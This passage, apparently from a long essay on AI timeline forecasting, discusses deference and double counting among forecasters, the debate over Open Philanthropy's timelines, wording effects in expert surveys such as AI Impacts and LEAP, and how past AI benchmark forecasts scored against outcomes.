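If 21 people instead wrote down what their own evidence pointed to and took a majority vote, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time. Cascades are also fragile, as Bikhchandani and his co-authors stressed. The public case for "early" never gets stronger than two people's evidence, however many people join, so one good piece of public evidence can overturn it.

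Forecasters have an advantage over the diners because they can publish probabilities and reasons. Person 3 thinks "early" is 70% likely, but would have thought it 93% likely if their private evidence had pointed to "early". If person 3 publishes the 70% figure, readers can work out that the private evidence pointed to "late", so no information is lost. But readers can work this out only if they know whose answers person 3 had already taken into account.

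### Double counting

People on the forums may treat the same evidence as new each time they hear it. This mistake may be more common there than cascades, in which people ignore their own evidence. In October 2022, Clarke's post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* warned that everyone might be treating everyone else's views as independent, when all of them came from perhaps ten people.

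A commenter on the post described a rule from a theoretical paper for learning from others, in which you multiply your own odds by the odds the other person gives. Someone who starts at even odds and hears one person put 70% on AI arriving before 2035 should then believe 70%. If ten people say 70%, multiplying ten times gives odds of about 4,800 to 1, or 99.98%. But if all ten got their figure from the same report, the listener should still believe 70%.

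Another commenter recalled hearing more than a dozen people say in 2018 that AI would very soon pass a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter talked to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later, but the people repeating it had added very little to whatever Hassabis knew.

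Forecasters' errors can be correlated even if nobody copies anyone, because they read the same papers and use the same data. The formula given earlier for averaging correlated estimates can be turned around to show how many independent forecasters a group is worth:

equivalent number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between any two of their errors. Twenty forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9, independent forecasters.

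| Correlation | 20 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the errors of 20 forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, a reader who treats the forecasters as independent will be more than three times too confident in their average. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI timelines, and one can't infer it from the forecasters' agreement, because they would also agree if they were all right.

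Polling more people helps little if the organisers choose them for similar views. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled people at an event in February 2026. In a comment on it, one EA Forum user complained that the organisers had invited people partly because of their views, given them memos by central figures in the same group, and then presented the results as agreement among leaders. The user guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The selection of guests is a more serious concern than the memos, which were about human takeovers aided by AI, not timelines, and so may have had little effect on the dates.

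### Deference among the forecasters

The people at the top of Clarke's ranking defer as well. Cotra has since written that she now defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, and to engineers there and at METR. She explained that they understand the arguments she considers most important and have far more hands-on experience with the best AI systems than she does.

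Kokotajlo also defers to Greenblatt. In his August 2026 forecast from coding uplift, he used a doubling time of five months instead of the three and a half that staff surveys suggested, partly because Greenblatt and Lifland both had a sense that the growth was slower. This moved the simple model's date from about November 2027 to May 2028. He also used a private estimate by Greenblatt to judge how large the speed-up already was.

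Lifland publishes his own forecast beside Kokotajlo's. A reader who averages the two counts Lifland's sense of the growth rate twice, and one who also includes Cotra's current view counts Greenblatt's more than once. Readers can notice this because Kokotajlo is open about deferring.

Some forecasters try to keep deference out of the numbers they publish. One EA Forum user, who put even odds on AI fully automating AI research within five years, usually states probabilities closer to the view they would hold without deferring, to avoid starting a cascade of deference. When they take other people's views into account, their range is somewhat wider and their median is later. The stated probabilities therefore share more of the user's own evidence but differ slightly from their best guess.

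### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

Cotra, whom respondents named in 2022, worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argued that this connection did serious damage. He believed that Open Philanthropy and much of the effective altruism movement expected AI too late and underestimated the risk of catastrophe, and that funding followed these beliefs, which crowded out better ones. He recalled staff telling him that Cotra's report represented the funder's view, and that MIRI should expect grant decisions to be based on roughly that view. He invited insiders to show that anyone who expected AI sooner, or thought catastrophe more likely, had controlled substantial money before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He said that evidence of tolerance for internal debate would not change his mind.

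The replies confirmed part of his account. On LessWrong, a researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that the organisation's view in about 2020 was roughly a 30-year median timeline and a 10% chance of catastrophe. Karnofsky, who oversaw its work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, said he had put even odds on transformative AI by 2060 and now puts more than even odds on it by about 2031. Cotra had once told EA Forum users that moving the date from 2050 to 2032 would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities, and that it was working on projects that could persuade it of much earlier dates.

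It is much less clear that the 30-year median decided where the money went. Suppose a grant would do 20 times as much good if AI arrives within 20 years as if it arrives later. Even a 10% chance of early arrival then accounts for more than two-thirds of the grant's expected value, so a funder that expects late AI can still spend mostly on the early case. Another reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argued that Open Philanthropy had done this, because many of its staff thought they could have more influence if AI came early. Karnofsky said he had spent a lot of time on what the organisation should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He also thought that doing what people with the shortest timelines wanted would often have been worse, since many of them wanted less policy work.

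Yudkowsky disagreed, answering that grants a funder makes just in case tend to produce papers that do more harm than good, because researchers learn what the funder wants to hear. But the researcher from the funded centre recalled that an Open Philanthropy employee had refused to share personal beliefs with the centre's staff, so that the staff would not adjust their views to match. This was a sensible precaution, but anyone could read the published reports. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from the memories of people with a stake in the answer. Sorting the grants by the AI arrival dates they were aimed at would be a better test.

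There is better evidence that Open Philanthropy influenced what people believed. In Clarke's survey, two years after Cotra's report, respondents deferred to her far more often than to any other named forecaster. The same researcher agreed that some communities deferred to Open Philanthropy a great deal, but thought its reputation for good thinking mattered more than its money. The researcher added that LessWrong users defer to Yudkowsky for similar reasons, and that both groups underestimate how much they defer. It is less clear whether this deference made people's timelines later, because several readers remember Cotra's 2050 estimate as surprisingly soon.

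Private forecasts were often earlier than the published one. In 2017, the philosopher Toby Ord collected AGI forecasts from eight staff members of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, including himself. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Nobody saw anyone else's forecast during the exercise, though they had presumably discussed the subject before. Ord thinks these dates have held up well and that they refute Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered that at about that time, close advisers to Open Philanthropy expected AI within 10 to 20 years.

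One LessWrong user described a private talk in 2018 by two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy on AI. They wanted to take early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality, fearing that open discussion would draw others into building AI without convincing them of the danger. If this was common, people who deferred to the published forecasts missed evidence that some insiders had. Publication delays had the same effect. Davidson's report gave earlier dates than Cotra's, and Open Philanthropy lists both among its staff's key writings. An engineer on the project said Davidson's basic model existed by December 2021, but the report came out two months after ChatGPT. Until then, Cotra's was the prominent forecast for outsiders to defer to.

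Open Philanthropy also ran a contest for essays that might change the worldview behind its AI grants, and received 135 submissions. According to Yudkowsky, all the prize money went to critiques arguing for later dates or lower risk. He took this as a sign that the organisation welcomed only that kind of dissent. Someone who replied to him doubted that it showed much, because Open Philanthropy did not seem excited by the entries and had taken over the contest after its original sponsor, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed.

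In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe a wider community of overlapping groups whose recruitment and research reinforce each other through online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. A newcomer there could read a date on a forum, hear it from a career adviser and find it again in a funder's report, then count it as three sources. The paper analyses how the community produces and spreads its claims, but does not measure whether the community's forecasts are less accurate than other people's.

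### When deference makes sense

Cotra spent more than a year on her report. Someone deciding whether to change careers can't repeat that work, and would probably do it worse if they tried. A field also gains from division of labour, with a few people studying timelines while others work on research or policy. Cotra's deference to Greenblatt is an example of this, since she gives specific reasons to think he knows more.

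An amateur can make their own forecast more accurate by deferring to a specialist. Suppose a specialist's date is typically off by 10 years and an amateur's by 20, with independent errors. Copying the specialist cuts the amateur's typical error to 10 years. Combining the two dates in the best proportion, with 80% of the weight on the specialist, cuts it only slightly further, to 8.9 years.

Deferring to a specialist can make a group's forecast worse. If 100 amateurs all copy a specialist whose forecast is off by 10 years, their average is also off by 10 years. If they keep their own views and their errors are independent, their average is off by only two years. But their errors probably aren't independent. With a correlation of just 0.3, their average is off by about 11 years, slightly worse than the specialist alone. Asking more people to form their own views improves the group's forecast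 only if they use different evidence, and people who read the same two forums may not.

Deference can also be selective. One commenter on Clarke's 2022 post described "anti-deference", in which people in AI safety dismiss experts who doubt that AGI is near, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, or even react to them by expecting AGI sooner. The commenter also thought the community paid too little attention to fields that might be relevant, such as the history of technology and mainstream cognitive science. Evidence from those fields might be weaker than a specialist's, but its errors would be less correlated with those in the forecasts the community already uses.

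### Stating whom one defers to

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke accepts that most people don't have time to form their own view. Clarke proposes that they say whose view they have adopted and how, and ask the same of anyone who gives them a date. One of Clarke's examples is a person who spent 30 minutes putting their own numbers into Cotra's framework, got a median of 2030, and says they haven't studied the report enough to know whether they accept its assumptions. Another is someone who admits, "I honestly don't know who to defer to".

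Saying whom you defer to takes one sentence and gives listeners the information they need to avoid double counting. It also makes people check whether they have good reasons for trusting that person. Clarke worried that groups of friends were converging on similar dates without good reason, though some variety between groups could be useful because each would prepare for a different future.

The proposal works only if people know when they are deferring, and often they don't. A commenter pointed out that someone who hears a technical argument for a date may believe they are judging the argument when they are trusting the speaker. The speaker has also chosen which arguments to pass on, and may not know or mention the best objections. Clarke admitted to often making this mistake. Forecasters can report two numbers, one based on their own reasoning and one that accounts for other people's views,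 but the same commenter found that the two tend to blend over time.

People may also be unwilling to say whom they defer to on timelines. One EA Forum user spent a year asking and rarely got a reply.

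## What surveys of experts show

Many people defer to a handful of forecasters, and surveys collect views from outside that group. An organiser can put one question to thousands of researchers, most of whom have probably never opened a timelines model. The answers show what those researchers believe and how much they disagree. Readers can't check whether the beliefs are accurate until the predicted dates have passed, but they can check whether the answers are consistent immediately. If two wordings of nearly the same question produce dates 70 years apart, at least one of the dates is badly wrong.

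### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts runs the best-known series of these surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost every question from 2016 and again went to authors at two major machine-learning conferences. It drew 738 responses, a rate of 17%, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 the team wrote to authors at six venues, offered them $50 each and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

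One question is about when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another is about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team fits a curve to each person's points and averages the curves. The 10% dates below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

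| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations, 50% chance | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| People answering (tasks / occupations) | 259 / 97 | 461 / 202 | 1,714 / 774 |

The date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The question had not changed, so wording can't explain the shift. The larger pool of respondents probably can't either, because those from the two original conferences answered much like the others. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds and are the obvious cause.

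The shorter-term forecasts changed much less. Of 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Respondents therefore probably don't work out the distant date from the nearer ones.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that recontacted people from the 2016 round. The date by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, while the date for an AI-written bestseller had moved from 2059 to 2034. The organisers had reworded many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 14-year delay was a change of mind.

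Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, wrote in *FAQ* in October 2025 that a 2024 round was complete and its results were "coming soon". They do not appear to have come out, so the newest published answers are three years old and predate reasoning models.

### How wording moves the date

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 104 years later in the 2022 survey and 69 years later in the 2023 survey. Because the organisers assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have held similar views on average, so the gap must come mainly from how the organisers asked. The 2023 gap is about five times as large as the shift in the forecast date for tasks between the two surveys.

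Grace and colleagues don't know which part of the wording is responsible. Only the tasks question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Unlike the tasks group, the occupations group first has to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines will take over last. Picturing a robot surgeon may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told not to.

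Forecasts also depend on the format of the answer. Half the respondents name the year by which an event has a given probability, and the other half give the probability for a given year. Adamczewski (2024) reexamined the raw 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Respondents who were asked how long it would take until machines had a 50% chance of doing every task gave a median answer of 20 years, while those asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 30%.

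Adamczewski then combined the tasks and occupations answers with equal weight, and used the median respondent at each date instead of the average probability.

| 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

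Combining the two questions makes it harder to quote only the more convenient date, as some papers do. Of the first 20 papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey, seven gave a date for at least one question. Six of those gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks, and the other gave both.

Few people may believe in the combined date of 2073, since it falls between two sets of answers that contradict each other. The combined curve also looks more certain than either original, even though it merges two groups that disagree. It has 55 years between its 20% and 80% points, compared with 79 for tasks. This is because it uses the median, which is not affected by how extreme the outlying answers are. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the average.

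The reanalysis is most useful for showing how widely the answers varied. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. The narrow band on the original chart shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for agreement.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people every month. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.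 The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They also gave the year they expected this agreement, assuming it would happen.

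The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047. The institute's own heading says that experts expect AGI "by 2050", but that date applies only if the event happens this century. Allowing for the other 20%:

0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance by 2050

A 50% chance overall requires a conditional probability of 62.5%, which is reached in about 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. This date is approximate because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. Still, quoting 2050 as the date with a 50% chance leaves out the condition and moves the forecast about seven years earlier.

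The institute did not report how these AGI dates had changed since the panel began, but it did repeat a mid-2025 question about how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. The public's average barely changed. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down, so many individual changes cancelled out.

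### Whether the dates follow measured trends

The surveys do include questions about inputs such as compute. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if any one of five inputs had been halved: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computation, training data, funding or algorithmic progress. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving algorithmic progress or researchers' effort would have slowed it least. Grace and colleagues stress that the differences were fairly small and that some respondents probably misunderstood the question, because so many answered 0% or 100%.

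The comparison also wasn't quite fair, because for computing costs "half" meant half as far on a log scale. If price-performance improves 1.3× a year, it rises about 14-fold in a decade, and half of that on a log scale is 3.7-fold. Respondents were therefore imagining a little over a quarter as much computation per dollar, but half as much funding or effort, and that difference alone could have put computing costs at the top.

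This question concerns the past, and the published results don't show whether the respondents who credit cheap computation most also expect AGI soonest. Respondents also estimated how far their own fields had advanced towards human level since they joined, which comes closer to a trend forecast. If a field covered a fifth of the distance in five years, it would need another 20 at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, reasonably close to the 24 years respondents gave directly for all tasks but far from the 93 years they gave for all occupations. This projection ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

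When LEAP's Wave 8 opened, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's measure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That is one doubling about every seven months, the same as METR's original trend. But the same group's median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so reaching eight hours even on the first day of 2030 would mean that each doubling took about two and a half years. Superforecasters said 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown. The experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, or the two medians may have come from different people's answers. The simplest explanation is that many of them answered the questions separately and did not extend a trend.

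The XPT, an earlier tournament for superforecasters, produced a similar puzzle. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 under a definition that required cheap AI to fully replace human labour or have a comparably profound effect. The article also put some of the superforecasters' input forecasts into Cotra's model, which gave a 3% chance that enough compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2030. This is close to the 1% chance of AGI by that year that they gave when asked directly. The match only weakly supports either figure, because it takes Cotra's model as given.

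The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes LEAP's later questions about AI-assisted research and the building of large data centres. LEAP keeps the same panel members and collects written reasons for their forecasts, which totalled 1.7 million words by 2025. Researchers could therefore test whether a person who raises their forecast for compute also brings their AGI date forward.

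### Researchers outside the safety community

Critics of the AI Impacts survey suspect that people worried about AI are more likely to answer it. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that just 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave a median risk of 5% for human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else.

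That comparison covers only risk, but safety researchers were 10.3% of respondents, which also limits how much they can have moved the dates. Even if all of them had been certain that machines would do all tasks by 2047, the other respondents would still have averaged 44% for that year, compared with 50% for all respondents. That would make their date later by some years, but not by decades. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave dates 11 years earlier than the rest and were less likely to respond, so a representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

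The gap between surveyed experts and AI safety forecasters seems to have widened. In 2022, AI researchers' median forecast for AI that could do all tasks was 2060, while Cotra's median for transformative AI was 2040 and Karnofsky's was 2060. By 2026, Karnofsky gave more than even odds that it would arrive by about 2031, while LEAP's experts said 2050. Their definitions differ, and LEAP's is demanding, but that probably doesn't explain a difference of two decades.

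Part of the disagreement may be about feedback, since the AI Futures Project's models assume that AI speeds up AI research. In 2023, the median AI researcher gave roughly even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct, and a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence. The median answers were the same in 2016 and 2022. A decade before the 2023 survey, respondents to the survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) expected superintelligence to follow high-level machine intelligence in less than 30 years. Researchers' views on what follows human-level AI have hardly changed, even though their forecasts of when it will arrive have shifted considerably.

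### Armstrong and Sotala's patterns

In their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and many people concluded that expertise in AI did not help people forecast it.

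Grace checked the data in 2016 and found that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts came from a misread spreadsheet. The column they used recorded how each person reached a prediction, not whether the person was an expert, and they agreed that it was an error. The clustering of predictions at 15 to 25 years did not depend on that column, but it may be exaggerated because people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a prediction than people who expect it in a century.

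Surveys avoid most of that selection, and their dates have not stayed a fixed number of years away. The date for all tasks was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The gap would not have nearly halved if respondents were just choosing a comfortable distance. But LEAP's date of 2050 was also 24 years away when panelists gave it in 2026. The two surveys asked different people about different milestones, so the match may be a coincidence.

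### The swing in 2026

Published timelines were getting longer during 2025. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that he was preparing a video to explain why, but that opinion reversed before it came out. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" that would need another decade of work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin attributes the change mainly to Claude Opus 4.5, the first model that many programmers trusted with a substantial project.

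The AI Futures Project's forecast dates also moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. LEAP's experts raised their expectations too, by 0.2 points on the impact scale.

Some of these changes in timelines seem to reflect mood. Epoch's capabilities index had been rising at the same faster rate since September 2024, so a forecaster who followed it had little reason to lengthen a timeline in autumn 2025 or shorten it that winter. Wiblin also points out that nobody had visibly removed the obstacles that pessimists cited in October, such as AI's inability to keep learning on the job. Many people changed their dates anyway, so either those obstacles mattered less than people had thought, or the obstacles had never been the main reason for the dates.

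People had also seen real evidence, which thousands of programmers had gathered for themselves, but not all of it favoured early dates. Mythos represented about six months of progress in three, but Anthropic's next model returned to the earlier pace. On OpenAI's GDPval, a set of well-defined professional tasks, AI graders preferred a human's answer to the best model's less than 5% of the time. But an AI system managing a café in Stockholm reduced the café's bank balance from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Forecasters who weighed these results independently could reasonably have moved their forecasts in different directions.

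It is hard to tell whether forecasters changed their minds because they saw the same evidence or because they influenced one another. Much of the evidence came from one company, Anthropic, including Opus 4.5, Mythos, the fastest revenue growth and the most cited staff surveys. Many of the forecasters also read one another. LEAP could help distinguish these causes because its panelists explain their forecasts in writing. Panelists who changed their minds because of the evidence should cite particular results, while those who followed other people should more often cite forecasts.

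## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Since 2016, forecasters have answered several hundred shorter-range questions about AI whose dates have now passed. Those answers can already be scored, unlike a forecast of AGI in 2050.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% therefore scores:

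(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens

(0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't

Lower Brier scores are better. Over many questions, someone who always answers 50% averages 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages about 0.33. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good score. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

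### Milestones from the 2016 expert survey

AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or folding laundry. Levermore (2023) checked which of these tasks AI had publicly done by February 2023. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could manage it within a year. To allow for that year, Levermore used the probabilities that experts had given for five and a half years after the survey.

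| Median expert's probability | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Levermore estimated that the experts had expected about nine tasks to be done, and judged that ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been about 0.27 if they had predicted that every task was 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had predicted that every task was 1.5 times closer.

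The experts judged the overall pace well, but their score of 0.21 is not impressive. Ten of the 32 tasks had been achieved, and giving every task a 31% probability would have produced the same score, although nobody could have known the right percentage in 2016. The experts did have some idea of which tasks would come first. Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks once and got a score of 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, which is still worse than the real forecasts. AI had advanced faster than the experts expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

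Some of the grades are debatable, and Levermore's 90% interval for the number of completed tasks runs from 7 to 15. The experts gave even odds that AI would beat people at the game Angry Birds within four years. Levermore marked this as a miss, but the most likely reason AI didn't succeed is that no major lab seriously tried.

An EA Forum user who had independently reached a similar result then looked at the 2022 survey and found its forecasts far less accurate than those from 2016. Respondents still thought several tasks were about five years away, including some that ChatGPT could do within months and at least one that AI had already done. The user suspected that the 2016 respondents had been lucky.

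### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
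| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising deliberately distorted images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters had not expected AI to pass 50% until 2025. Two things may have contributed: the average payout was only about $20 per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide some of the ranges could be. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with an excellent record, and the 2022 result was already near the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

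The size of the error in the MATH forecast depends on the question's closing date. Google's Minerva model set the new record on June 30, the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, when the record was still about 7%, the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic.

The second year went better for some forecasters. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for June 2023, and the results landed at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had, and Hypermind the worst. Hypermind's MMLU forecast was again far too low. Its median for the following summer was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that combining the methods of two existing models should already give 74.2%. He had tried to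 list the likely sources of improvement and add up their effects, which would have caught that mistake. His ranking covers only two benchmarks and includes his own forecasts.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), also held in 2022, included 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

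| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, experts had given the four results a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Better language models produced all four results, so anyone who underestimated the models was likely to miss every time, and the misses are not four independent pieces of evidence. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters must have been more accurate than the experts on other subjects. Participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024,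 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

Metaculus forecasters made errors in both directions in predicting AI progress. Open Philanthropy commissioned a 111-question tournament from the site, and 69 questions had resolved by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no bias across all the questions together, but the forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The compute result is less relevant to timelines than it sounds, because some of those questions were about general-purpose supercomputers that do little AI work.

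About 70% of the Metaculus forecasts beat a guess that spread probability evenly over the possible range. Despite the prize money, the crowd's average score was still well below its average on the site's other numerical questions. When the crowd was too optimistic, the result tended to fall below the 10th percentile of its forecast.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, ran the most detailed recent test of AI forecasts. Between late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Most people came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. The respondents were fairly junior, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

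| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Actual | 80% intervals containing the actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
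| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Between a third and two-fifths of respondents gave usable 80% intervals. Of the 906 intervals, 77.5% contained the true value, which is close to the ideal. But these intervals cover only seven outcomes, so one different result could have changed the total noticeably. (Epoch also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing, and the share for that row may reflect the older figure.)

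The FrontierMath median was accurate partly because errors cancelled. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch read the few dozen written explanations and found two likely reasons. Some respondents said the benchmark looked hard, without extrapolating from the rise in scores on such tests. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, but the companies published them. Only a small share of respondents wrote explanations, so how much each reason contributed is uncertain.

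Respondents extrapolated revenue, and their median forecast was too low by almost half. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from the correct figure would give about $22 billion. The outdated number therefore accounts for roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold, while many respondents had assumed two- to threefold.

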